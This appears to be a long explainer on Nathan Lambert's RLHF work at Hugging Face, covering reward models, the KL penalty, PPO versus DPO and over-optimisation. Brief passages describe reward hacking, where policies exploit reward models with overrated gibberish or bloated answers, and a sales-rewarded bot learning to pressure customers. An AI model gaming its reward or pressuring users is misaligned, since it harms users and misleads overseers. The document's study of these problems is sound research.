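# Nathan Lambert's talks and writing on RLHF at Hugging Face, 2022–2023

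## The December 2022 explainer: what RLHF is and how Lambert came to explain it

Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher who became one of the main public explainers of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in late 2022 and 2023. RLHF trains a language model to produce answers that a second model, fitted to human judgements, scores highly. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. At the time, few people outside a handful of laboratories knew how the method worked. Lambert was then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models and datasets and maintains software for training them. The company later formed a team, H4, that worked on RLHF tools, datasets and models in the open.

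Lambert trained in robotics, not language. In *Farewell Ai2*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he recalls arriving at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2017 to study microscopic machines and realising that he should be working on AI. He asked two well-known professors, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, to advise him, and both said no. He finished a doctorate on robotics and machine learning in 2022, advised by Kristofer Pister and Roberto Calandra, according to *Nathan Lambert*, a biography from the research training programme MATS. He joined Hugging Face in May 2022 and left in October 2023 for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, where he came to lead the later training stages of its open Olmo models. According to Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, he now heads Trillium Labs,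 a non-profit for open research on frontier AI. His textbook on RLHF came out in July 2026, according to Manning's *Nathan Lambert*.

On 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release, Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla published the post that tied Lambert's name to RLHF. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, which appeared on Hugging Face's blog, starts from the problem that nobody can write a formula for a good answer. A story should be inventive, a factual passage should be true, and code should run. The usual training objective only measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare a text with a reference text by simple rules. RLHF uses human judgement in place of a formula, and the post divides the process into three stages.

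### The starting model

Pretraining, the first stage, produces a base model that can only predict how a text continues. In lecture slides from March 2026, Lambert compares how two models responded to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to name the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by training the same base model further, responded as if to a question, naming Bush and giving the dates of his two terms.

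OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had started from models of very different sizes. Anthropic's ranged from 10 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and DeepMind's reached 280 billion. Before RLHF, some developers also put the base model through instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and good answers. In the Hugging Face post, this step is an optional refinement of stage one.

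That part of the scheme aged least well. Class Central's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* outlines a public lecture that Lambert gave four days later, which already had a separate heading for supervised fine-tuning, the more general name for such training. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) gives the canonical recipe of 2022 and 2023 as supervised fine-tuning, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning, with pretraining assumed. A reader who followed the post exactly could have gone straight from a base model to RLHF, although the authors did say that the process needs a starting model that responds well to varied instructions.

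### The reward model

The second stage trains a reward model to score answers according to human preferences. Developers have the language model answer a set of prompts, then ask people which answers are better. Anthropic gathered its data mainly with a chat tool on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, while OpenAI drew on prompts that users had sent to GPT-3. The reward model learns from this preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labelled. It gives each answer a single score because existing reinforcement learning algorithms require one.

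Annotators are asked to compare answers rather than score them because, as the Hugging Face post explains, people's values differ, which makes their scores noisy and uncalibrated. One annotator's 7 out of 10 may be another's 4, even if both would pick the same answer from a pair. A comparison records that choice without depending on how each person uses the scale. In *RLHF 201*, a later Latent Space podcast episode, Lambert gave another reason for relying on judgements, which is that evaluating a result is easier than producing it for many tasks. Someone who can't write a good poem can still say which of two poems they like. Annotators may still disagree when comparing answers, and the four authors warned that disagreement adds variance to data that has no ground truth.

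The authors mentioned Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, as one way of turning head-to-head results into scores. The more usual method comes from the wider literature, including OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It trains the reward model on the pairs themselves, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

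P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward model's training loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

If the reward model scores both answers equally, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other and rises to 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, and a score of 3.0 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

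Lambert and his co-authors had the intuition that a reward model needs about as much capacity to judge a text as a language model needs to write it. Anthropic and DeepMind had used reward models roughly the same size as their language models, but OpenAI had successfully paired a language model of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion. The post presents this mismatch as a curiosity and doesn't try to explain it, which was fair given only three examples.

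### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The third stage trains the language model against the reward model. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy. Its possible actions are the tokens it can write next, often around 50,000, and its observation is the text so far. The number of possible observations is roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length, far more than in earlier reinforcement learning. The authors noted that people had long thought it impossible to train a language model this way.

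In each round of training, the policy generates an answer to a prompt from the dataset. The reward model takes the prompt and answer together and returns a score. The training program then compares the probabilities that the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model assign to each token of the answer. The more they differ, the more it deducts from the score. Finally, an algorithm, in most early systems Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), changes the policy's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, because large changes tend to ruin the training. It also learns only from answers the current policy has just generated, so each batch requires new answers and scores.

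The deduction is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The final reward is

r = reward model score − λ × KL

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. PPO's own limit restrains each step, whereas the KL penalty restrains the total distance from the starting model. It is there because a reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure will find text that scores well and reads as nonsense.

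In an invented example with λ set to 0.1, a sensible answer scores 2.0 and has a KL of 1, so it nets 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. Gibberish that the reward model overrates scores 3.0 but has a KL of 12, so it nets 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8, slightly less than the sensible answer. In practice, programs estimate KL from the sampled text as the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. On that estimate, a KL of 1 means the policy is about 2.7 times as likely to produce the answer, and a KL of 12 means about 163,000 times as likely, so the larger penalty falls on text that the starting model would almost never have written.

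The margin depends on the weight, λ. Below about 0.09, the gibberish gets the higher total, and at 0.1 it would also do so if the reward model scored it slightly higher, at 3.2. If λ is very large, the policy hardly moves from where it began, and the human feedback has little effect. The penalty discourages over-optimisation, in which the score climbs while the answers get worse. It cannot correct a reward model that gives the wrong scores to answers close to what the starting model would write.

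The explainer first got part of this wrong. Lambert and his co-authors later thanked Igor Kotenkov for finding a technical error in the KL term, in both the diagram and the description, and Robert Kirk for correcting facts about particular systems. Because the diagram can suggest that both models write the answer, the current Hugging Face page notes that only the policy writes it and that the frozen model only supplies probabilities for it. The explainer is still inconsistent about OpenAI's starting model, which it describes as a smaller version of GPT-3 in one place and as having 175 billion parameters, the size of the full GPT-3, in another. Neither error affects the main structure, which matches the InstructGPT recipe as Lambert still teaches it.

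### What the authors called unsettled

The post is unusually frank for an introduction about how little anyone outside the large laboratories knew. Lambert and his co-authors wrote that there was no clear answer on which base model to start from, and that this lack of clear answers would be a common theme. Some of the policy's parameters were often frozen during the last stage, because updating all of a model with 10 or 100 billion parameters is so expensive, but they called the question of how many to freeze an open research problem. They also noted that models trained with RLHF still stated falsehoods without any sign of doubt.

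They wrote that most applications of RLHF used about 50,000 labelled comparisons. Collecting these cost less than paying people to write good answers, which often meant hiring part-time staff, but probably still more than academic laboratories could afford. The only large public dataset for a general language model came from Anthropic, though there were a few smaller ones for single tasks such as summarising. Anyone hoping to reproduce ChatGPT in the open would therefore start with Anthropic's data or find a way to pay for more.

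They also doubted that PPO was necessary. They wrote that it was a relatively old algorithm and that there was no structural reason others could not do better. DeepMind had already used a different algorithm, A2C, for its Gopher model. The explainer's main candidate was offline reinforcement learning, particularly implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). Offline methods learn from a fixed set of text, so they avoid running a large reward model on every new answer.

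The doubt proved better founded than the proposed candidate. In mid-2023, researchers at Stanford published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It caught on after Hugging Face released Zephyr that autumn. Lambert told Super Data Science's *SDS 791* (2024) that Zephyr was the first model to make a real breakthrough with the method. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, from early 2024, Castricato said PPO could work very well on text, but only for a team able to launch hundreds of training runs and stop nearly all of them within the first few steps, which few people outside a company could do.

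Castricato also believed that ILQL would have taken DPO's place if it had come out a week after ChatGPT, but DPO's simplicity looks like the better explanation for its success. ILQL had a chance at that time, since the December post recommended it to a large audience nine days after ChatGPT's release and Castricato's own software already supported it. Castricato concedes in the same conversation that DPO is much simpler. PPO also remained in use, and in June 2024 Lambert told Super Data Science that more models trained with it were on the way.

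### How the post came about, and what followed

Lambert says in Interconnects that he "wasted" his time at Hugging Face until ChatGPT was released, then used his background in reinforcement learning to write the post. He also says that he learned about language models in 2023. So in December 2022 he knew reinforcement learning, but the knowledge of language models had to come from somebody else.

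Lambert said in his introduction to the 2024 Interconnects interview that he thought Castricato had provided most of the information in the post. He said that people now pointed to him as the face of RLHF, but that he went to Castricato with his own questions. He remembered asking how RLHF worked because he had a blog post to write, while Castricato was busy training large models. Castricato and Havrilla had earlier copied TRL, von Werra's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, intending only to make it run on larger clusters. They ended up rewriting it as TRLX and founding a group, CarperAI, around it.

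Three of the four authors had built RLHF software, and two of the three tools the post recommends were their own. This helps explain the post's practical detail and may also explain some optimism. The authors described TRLX as ready for production use on models of 33 billion parameters, whereas Castricato later recalled that PPO needed an "insane" number of tricks at the largest scales the team tried, 70 to 100 billion parameters and about 100 GPUs.

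The lecture, "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: From Zero to ChatGPT", followed on 13 December 2022 and was the first of many such talks. Class Central's outline begins with what reinforcement learning is and where it came from, goes through the stages of RLHF, compares ChatGPT with Anthropic's work, and ends with open problems and audience questions, some about the open-source community.

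More than three years later, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that the post "went viral" and that Hugging Face decided it would be good for him to form a team around the success. He doesn't name the team or say when it was founded. Other descriptions broadly agree but differ over his share. The hosts of Latent Space said that he "bootstrapped" the RLHF team, while MATS and the introduction to his Super Data Science interview say he "helped build" it. Such biographies usually begin as the subject's own text, so they add little independent support. Castricato's memory of the same weeks is better evidence of the mood, though not of Hugging Face's decision. In Castricato's account, stars on the TRLX code repository, which are like bookmarks, rose sharply after ChatGPT, and the first wave of interest came from bloggers and people with small models, whereas CarperAI had built for companies with a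 thousand GPUs. Those newcomers were the natural readers of an introduction, and Hugging Face had reason to want them as users.

On its public page, the Hugging Face H4 team said it was "focused on aligning language models to be helpful, honest, harmless, and huggy". The first three adjectives, which the December post had mentioned, are Anthropic's criteria for a good assistant. The fourth is a joke on the company's name and completes the four Hs. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who worked on language model alignment, said in a November 2023 interview, Humans of AI's *Inside Hugging Face with Lewis Tunstall*, that part of the work was trying to create something similar to ChatGPT with open-source tools and models, and to publish all the code and data that went into it. Tunstall also said that across the company's research, product and open-source work, small teams of two to four people,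 without managers, decided for themselves what would help the community most.

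## The 2023 talks: a plan for reproducing ChatGPT in the open, and the problems in its way

On 9 March 2023, three months after the explainer came out, Lambert gave a talk called *Pathways to Open Reproduction of ChatGPT*. He went over the three stages of RLHF again, then explained what a group outside OpenAI would need to build a comparable model in the open, and what it could not yet get.

Lambert began with harm, asking in his slides how anyone could write a loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, for what is fair, ethical or safe. His answer was "Do not write a loss function for preferences, model them!" The explainer had used the same reasoning about what makes an answer good, and Lambert now applied it to harm. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align language models, makes the same argument.

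The argument shows why RLHF needs people, but not whose idea of fairness the model learns. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) notes that OpenAI selected annotators for agreement with its researchers' judgements, and that roughly half of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. A reward model trained on their choices predicts what those people would pick when following their instructions. Those picks may not be fair, and the company's hiring decisions partly determine which idea of fairness the model learns.

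### What an open reproduction lacked

Outsiders knew little about how ChatGPT was built. Lambert passed on what he said were rumours that OpenAI had raised its annotation budget about tenfold, into the millions of dollars, that ChatGPT had on the order of 10 billion parameters, and that OpenAI had built it quickly in autumn 2022. In January, Lambert and three colleagues had compared five chatbots in Hugging Face's *What Makes a Dialog Agent Useful?* (2023). They filled ChatGPT's column with details of InstructGPT because OpenAI had not documented ChatGPT. In practice, anyone reproducing ChatGPT had to follow the InstructGPT paper and guess the rest.

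The first gap was a lack of suitable prompts. Public collections included Anthropic's preference data, crowdsourced instructions, and Self-Instruct, which used GPT-3 to write new tasks from a few human examples. But Lambert said that the data available to academics focused on benchmarks, whereas a chatbot needs very high-quality examples of what its users will ask. He suggested that Hugging Face might gather these through Spaces, the demos it hosts, much as OpenAI had used its customers' prompts.

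Base models were easier to find. Meta had OPT and the new LLaMA, the research group EleutherAI had GPT-NeoX, and Hugging Face had helped build BLOOM. But nobody had released an instruction-tuned model as good as GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT. Lambert said that a weaker base model needs more supervised training and annotation, which would make the later stages more expensive.

A team could buy annotation from Scale AI, Surge AI, Toloka, Amazon Mechanical Turk or Upwork, but the data was expensive. Lambert also listed product design, user experience and red-teaming (having people try to provoke harmful answers), all needed at scale and hard to publish as a dataset or a file of weights. A year later, in *Aligning Open Language Models*, Lambert called the goal of an open ChatGPT "so wild". He recalled several meetings where people urged him to build one, although ChatGPT is a product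 and nobody can open-source a whole system like that.

The reinforcement learning also caused problems. Lambert listed three "normal things with meh results". He marked two as failures: a change to how PPO predicts future reward, and a different way of approximating the KL penalty. He gave a shrug to the third, a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

The KL idea came from a note by John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead author of PPO. Let r be the starting model's probability for a piece of text divided by the policy's. The usual estimate of KL is then −log r, which can be negative, although true KL never is. One alternative in Schulman's note is

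(r − 1) − log r

which has the same average but never falls below zero. If r is 2, the usual estimate is −0.69 and the alternative is 0.31. DeepSeek built this estimator into GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that it published in 2024 and that many developers adopted. Lambert gave no figures for his trials, so they are better read as a report from the workshop than as evidence against the methods. He also said that he was always fighting instability. His remedies were to lower the learning rate, watch the gradients and activations for spikes, and save copies of the model so that a failed run could restart.

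### What listeners learned about H4

Lambert thanked seven colleagues under the heading "The RLHF team": Nazneen Rajani, Lewis Tunstall, Thomas Wolf, Tristan Thrush, Edward Beeching, Leandro von Werra and Younes Belkada. Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which suggests the work had support at the top of the company. Lambert said Hugging Face would contribute tools, datasets, models and tutorials. TRL was already available, and he said training and evaluation code was "coming soon".

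Lambert also pointed listeners to three projects from other groups. Open Assistant, organised by the non-profit LAION, was building a complete product with volunteers. The other two, CarperAI's TRLX and the Allen Institute's RL4LMs, were software libraries. According to *4th November 2023* (Willison, 2023), Open Assistant's founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced on 24 October that it was closing because it could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and moderation. Its dataset outlasted the project, and in 2024 Lambert called the dataset probably the first major success of the period.

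Some of H4's promised code came within a month, with StackLLaMA, a worked example of RLHF on Meta's LLaMA. A fuller release followed on 10 November, when *The Alignment Handbook* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), the team's main guide, provided the code for training Zephyr. Lambert is among the authors, though he had left Hugging Face the month before. They wrote that there were few public resources on how to train such models, what data to collect and what to measure, much the same gaps Lambert had described in March. They planned to cover supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO and rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the best. The initial release did not cover PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, although Lambert's talk eight months earlier had been built around reinforcement learning.

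The team described narrower aims than the title of Lambert's talk suggested. In *Recipe for Training Helpful Chatbots*, a Stanford CS25 lecture from autumn 2023, Rajani said that H4 had spent the year looking for a recipe. It would start from an existing open pretrained model and recreate the "secret sauce" of alignment by following the three steps in the InstructGPT paper. This was realistic for a small team, and it was closer to the middle of Lambert's talk than to the promise of an open ChatGPT.

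The talk and the work differed most on safety. Lambert had introduced RLHF as a way to reduce harm, but Rajani said that H4 put helpfulness ahead of honesty and harmlessness when it collected preference data. Its models were still weak, and the team wanted them to be capable first. In Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, Lambert acknowledged that H4 had warned users that its early models could produce harmful text, but had not "reckon[ed] deeply" with still putting capabilities before safety. He thought this probably reflected the wishes of the open-source developers Hugging Face serves.

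### One module at a time

Lambert proposed that researchers without OpenAI's budget study RLHF "one module at a time". They could change one part of the system, hold the rest fixed and see what happened.

He thought the language model was the hardest part to research, and suggested studying the effects of instruction tuning. For preference models, he suggested going beyond pairwise comparisons, or examining how to choose the data and how the reward model's design should relate to the policy's. On algorithms, he wanted more stable methods with fewer settings to tune, better handling of uncertainty and lower costs, and he asked whether reinforcement learning was needed at all. The Hugging Face post in January had raised the possibility that better data for supervised training could do the same job. His questions about the whole system included how to evaluate it and whether RLHF would work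 for images or code.

The plan suits academic budgets, but the modules are not fully separable. Casper and colleagues explain that researchers usually test a reward model by training a policy against it and judging the policy's answers, so a bad result might come from the reward model, the algorithm or its settings. If the team also collects new preferences on the policy's answers, the policy influences what the next reward model learns.

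Lambert's most ambitious suggestion was to reward whole conversations. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores one answer to one prompt. With an outcome reward, training would depend on how the conversation ended, for example on whether a customer bought something or left satisfied. Suppose a support bot can either guess at a fix or first ask which printer model the customer owns. Annotators might score the guess at 0.6 and the question at 0.4. But if asking solves the problem 80% of the time and guessing 50%, a reward of 1 for each solved problem would average 0.8 for asking and 0.5 for guessing, so training would favour asking.

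Lambert saw this as a return to what reinforcement learning had long been good at, choosing a series of steps towards a later result. It is also harder, because one result has to serve as feedback on many messages, and training needs real users or a simulation of them. The reward can be a poor guide as well, since a bot rewarded for each sale may learn to pressure customers. Outcome rewards later became central to training, but in a form that avoids much of this difficulty. In Lambert's later course slides, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves models on questions whose answers a program can check, which is much easier than confirming that a customer is satisfied.

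### Schulman on over-optimisation

Lambert continued teaching through the summer, taking part in a tutorial with Anthropic at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In July, he and Dmitry Ustalov gave a tutorial on RLHF at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in Hawaii. There he met Luca Soldaini, who told him that the Allen Institute was hiring.

Lambert wrote about the conference in *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, on Interconnects. Several companies had told him off the record that much of their success came from clever reward design for particular uses. The public discussion was less advanced, and Lambert concentrated on a talk by Schulman about proxy objectives. In RLHF, the reward model's score is a proxy for the real goal, a chatbot that people find useful. Schulman defined over-optimisation as what happens when pushing up the proxy improves results on the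 real goal at first and then makes them worse.

OpenAI had already tried to chart that turn. In 2022, Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton compared PPO with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting model, they found that the true reward under best-of-N roughly followed

true reward = d × (α − βd)

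where α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. In an invented case with α at 1 and β at 0.2, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and returns to zero when d is 5. The proxy score can go on rising throughout.

According to Interconnects, Schulman's intuition was that PPO uses KL less efficiently than best-of-N. Lambert concluded that PPO is more powerful but needs more care, and that academics and small groups should probably start with best-of-N. Best-of-N is safer because its KL has an upper limit that PPO's lacks. By a standard formula, that limit is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Reaching a KL of 10 would take about 60,000 answers per prompt.

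Lambert objected to how researchers had obtained the curves. Measuring the real goal at every point would mean paying people to judge answers repeatedly, so the OpenAI team simulated their judgments with a large "gold" reward model trained on human choices. The gold model labelled new comparisons, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and checked how the gold model scored them. Lambert argued that such stand-ins would never be as good as the reward models behind GPT-4 or Claude, and he was surprised that Schulman found the resulting laws convincing.

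Both positions are reasonable. The simulation can show that answers improve and then decline, and how the size of the reward model affects the decline. It can't show when the decline would begin for a commercial model, and it misses any fault that the gold model shares with the reward models trained to imitate it. If both score long answers too highly, for example, the gold score will keep rising as the answers become bloated. In 2024, Lambert described in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* how preference training had made many open models so long-winded that the makers of two popular automatic tests added corrections for length. He also warned that the KL penalty might not prevent this, because a large model can change a lot while staying close to its starting point on the measured text.

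Schulman also discussed problems with the training objective and with how companies collect preferences. Lambert thought the discussion pointed towards using signals from ordinary use, such as a user asking for another answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. This is close to his own idea from March, and he saw the same risk, that reinforcement learning can more easily exploit a more specific reward.

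### Which problems are fundamental?

The survey by Casper and colleagues appeared around the time of the conference. Its 32 authors reviewed more than 250 papers and listed 23 problems with RLHF. They called 13 "tractable", meaning that better methods could address them within RLHF, and 10 "fundamental", meaning that fully overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental | Example of a fundamental problem |
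|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | People cannot judge very difficult work well |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | The policy may fail in new situations even if every training reward was right |
| Training both models together | 2 | 0 | None |

Comparisons can lose information even when annotators answer honestly, because they record which answer won but not by how much. Suppose annotators always value answer type A at 1. They value type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merits and give it 0 in the other 60%. B is worth 4 to them on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula would therefore score A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

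Lambert, who had friends among the authors, was glad to have the problems in one place and expected the paper to be a starting point for many graduate students. But he wrote on Interconnects that, from his technical perspective, a lot of the labels seemed the wrong way round, though he did not say which ones he would change. He also thought that the paper presented faults in the current technical set-up as future problems, and that this would look odd within a year.

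The paper's appendix, which gives a reason for each label, partly supports him. It describes five of the labels as marginal. It calls vulnerability to attack tractable, but says that guaranteed protection against realistic attacks had so far proved intractable. It lists as fundamental the risk that reward models will generalise badly, but says that better sampling can and should address this. The entry on a diverse society doesn't meet the paper's own definition of "fundamental", because it describes the problem as a limitation of AI alignment in general, which giving up RLHF would not remove.

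Their case is much stronger where the limit comes from people. They cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. A better algorithm would not help those evaluators, and it might train the policy to make errors that are harder to spot. AI assistance could help, but then somebody has to make sure the assistant is trustworthy. DPO changed the technical set-up within months but did not solve this problem, because it still learns from somebody's judgement of which answer is better.

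The two sides were closer on what to do next. The authors wanted companies to disclose how they choose annotators, collect feedback and test reward models, and Lambert was also arguing for more transparency. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a shorter summary, added that RLHF had undergone a "capabilities capture", meaning that its use for making models more capable had overtaken its use for safety. H4's decision to work on helpfulness first is a small example of that, by Lambert's own account.

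### How the March forecasts turned out

In March, Lambert put open models about a year and a half behind closed ones, "for now!", on his slide about pretraining. He also predicted that progress towards an open reproduction would feel like nothing and then happen all at once.

The second looked right within days. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model. Lambert recalled that afterwards "it felt like there was a new model every week". But OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, so open projects already had a newer model to match. Most of the new open models relied on supervised training, often with text from OpenAI's models, and did not use the human preferences that were central to his talk.

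Lambert thought progress had slowed by the summer. H4 had published a method for running RLHF on models of 7 billion parameters, perhaps even on a consumer graphics card. The method trained a small set of added weights and left the rest unchanged. Lambert remembered the excitement, and then weeks of wondering why nobody had used it to train a really good model. He later attributed this to a limitation of the technique.

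Whether the gap then closed depends on what "open" means. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run it. An open recipe also includes the data, code and settings used to turn the base model into the finished one. In spring 2024, Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models scored very high on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Meta had released the models' weights but not the data used in their final training. At about the same time, 17 months after ChatGPT's release, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that there was still no fully open replication of ChatGPT's fine-tuning, and that people were much further from one than most believed. He warned readers not to trust papers in which a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 on an automatic test.

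He also proposed measuring the difference by how long it would take anyone outside Meta to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model as well as Meta had. Everyone would start from the same weights, so any gap would come from the recipe. That summer he began organising the Allen Institute's attempt, Tülu 3, which aimed to beat Meta's final training on Meta's base model. The institute released it in the autumn with its data and code, and reported higher average scores than Meta's versions. For a short time, a fully open recipe matched a leading open-weight model, but not the best closed ones.

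In his farewell to the institute in June 2026, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that fully open recipes for post-training, the stages after pretraining, were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and that the gap was growing. He based this on the pace of releases from open and closed laboratories, which were improving quickly with new methods, including training for agents. This is one practitioner's judgement, and he was leaving partly to work on the problem, but he had spent three years building such recipes. His claim is also only about recipes, so strong models could still be available for anyone to download.

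## The Interconnects newsletter: what a reward model does and does not capture

Lambert was already writing a newsletter, Democratizing Automation, before ChatGPT came out. Soon after the release, according to the newsletter, he turned it from a hobby into a weekly commitment. It became Interconnects in the week of 17 April 2023. Lambert had told readers on 12 April to expect changes the following week, and the Interconnects post *Stop 'reinventing' everything to solve alignment*, dated 17 April 2024, places the anniversary "this week".

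In Interconnects' *The next chapter*, Lambert explained that the newsletter's old name was poor branding and did not describe what he was building. An interconnect passes information between computing devices, such as the graphics processors in a training cluster. Interconnects often limit how fast a large model can train, though few people outside the field have heard of them. Lambert wanted his writing to connect groups of people in the same way. His favourite example was language researchers, who had ended up building the most capable action-taking models and now needed to hear from people who knew reinforcement learning.

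Interconnects' first widely read essay, *Behind the curtain* (2023), appeared on 5 April under the newsletter's old name. It described everyone working in AI that spring as highly motivated, close to burning out and afraid that a rival would publish first. Lambert later told Latent Space that it was his "first real breakout piece". In the essay he also complained that RLHF raised many social questions which OpenAI and Anthropic would probably avoid for political or product reasons. He had published one essay on those questions nine days earlier, and he published another a week later.

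### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert's earlier essay, *The implicit dynamics of optimizing costs vs. rewards vs. preferences*, now on Interconnects, compares three ways of telling a machine what to aim for. Engineers write a cost as a formula, such as a robot's distance from its target. An environment supplies a reward, such as the score in a game. A preference function is fitted to measurements of what people chose.

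Multiplying a cost by −1 turns it into a reward, but many rewards give the learner much less information. Lambert's example was a cart with a pole hinged to it. If the task is to keep the pole upright, every moment of balance earns a reward, and algorithms learn it easily. If the pole starts out hanging down and the algorithm earns nothing until the pole reaches the top, it has to succeed by chance before it can learn anything. Preferences define the problem even less precisely, and Lambert thought the resulting systems were "less of solutions and more of best-attempts".

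His main worry was that people's preferences change while someone is measuring them. People tend to like what they have seen often, repeat activities that led to something pleasant, and enjoy new things less over time. An annotator who has read hundreds of answers with bullet points may come to prefer bullet points. A reward model trained on last month's choices therefore lags behind annotators' current preferences.

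Lambert overstated one contrast when he wrote that costs and rewards are deterministic, so that the same action in the same situation always brings the same value. Textbook reinforcement learning also allows random rewards, as long as their probabilities stay fixed. A trained reward model is deterministic, since it gives the same text the same score every time. The uncertainty is in the labels, and a single score doesn't show it. Suppose annotators choose a blunt answer over a gentle one 70% of the time. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula will score the blunt answer about 0.85 higher, whether each annotator chooses it 70% of the time or 70% of annotators always choose it and the rest never do. Lambert compared this to learning one score for a game with several scoring systems, without knowing which was in use.

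The scores are also purely relative. The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it, and that amount can differ from one prompt to the next. Training on pairs therefore doesn't teach the reward model whether an answer is good enough. If annotators compare two sets of dangerous instructions and pick the clearer one, the loss includes no signal that both are unacceptable. Lambert pointed out that the only other grounding is what the model learned in pretraining, which he doubted would satisfy many engineers who care about society.

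### Objective mismatch

Developers judge a reward model by whether the chatbot trained on it improves, and rarely check whether it describes people's preferences accurately. Lambert recognised this problem from his doctoral field, model-based reinforcement learning, where it is called objective mismatch. In that field, a robot learns to predict the effects of its movements and uses those predictions to plan. Engineers train the predictor to be accurate on average, but a predictor with a better average may still be wrong in the few situations that determine whether the robot finishes its task.

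In RLHF, the mismatch means that a company can have a popular chatbot whose reward model represents its users badly. Lambert thought that a better model of preferences might even lower benchmark results while reducing harm to historically underrepresented groups. He gave no measurements to support this, and outsiders had almost no way to make any. He added that researchers already knew how to make reward models estimate their own uncertainty, or let users adjust them, but had left such features out because they didn't improve the final result.

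Lambert proposed that a medium-sized laboratory, evidently Hugging Face, release a generally capable preference model for academics to test. He wrote that once engineering there had settled down, training "valuable and understood preference models" was at the top of his list, and he expected such models to be more widely useful than another chatbot. This was a personal priority, and H4's best-known release, Zephyr, was trained with DPO, without a reward model.

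### Preferences, behaviour and votes that go in a circle

In *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* (Interconnects, 12 April), Lambert objected to the term "preference model". He expected chatbot companies to start rewarding whatever kept people engaged, using signals such as long pauses and clicks on the "regenerate" button. A model trained on those signals would predict behaviour, and he argued that calling it a preference model would be like calling TikTok's recommendation system one. He reserved the term for a model that lets users define what they want, and wrote that no one had such a model.

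One reader asked in the comments about revealed preferences, the economists' term for preferences inferred from what people do. This question points to a weakness in Lambert's warning, because he had written that user behaviour probably reveals preferences better than the thumbs-up button does. If so, behaviour is evidence about preferences. His warning is more convincing as a point about who chooses the target, since a click shows that someone stayed, but the company decides that staying counts as success.

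Lambert also wrote that reward models used pairwise choices "with none of the decision theory that would enable properties like transitivity". Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Taken literally, his claim is wrong about the models. They produce numbers, and if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The problem lies in the votes, which can break the rule even when every voter follows it. As an illustration, suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst:

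| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A | B | C |
| Second person | B | C | A |
| Third person | C | A | B |

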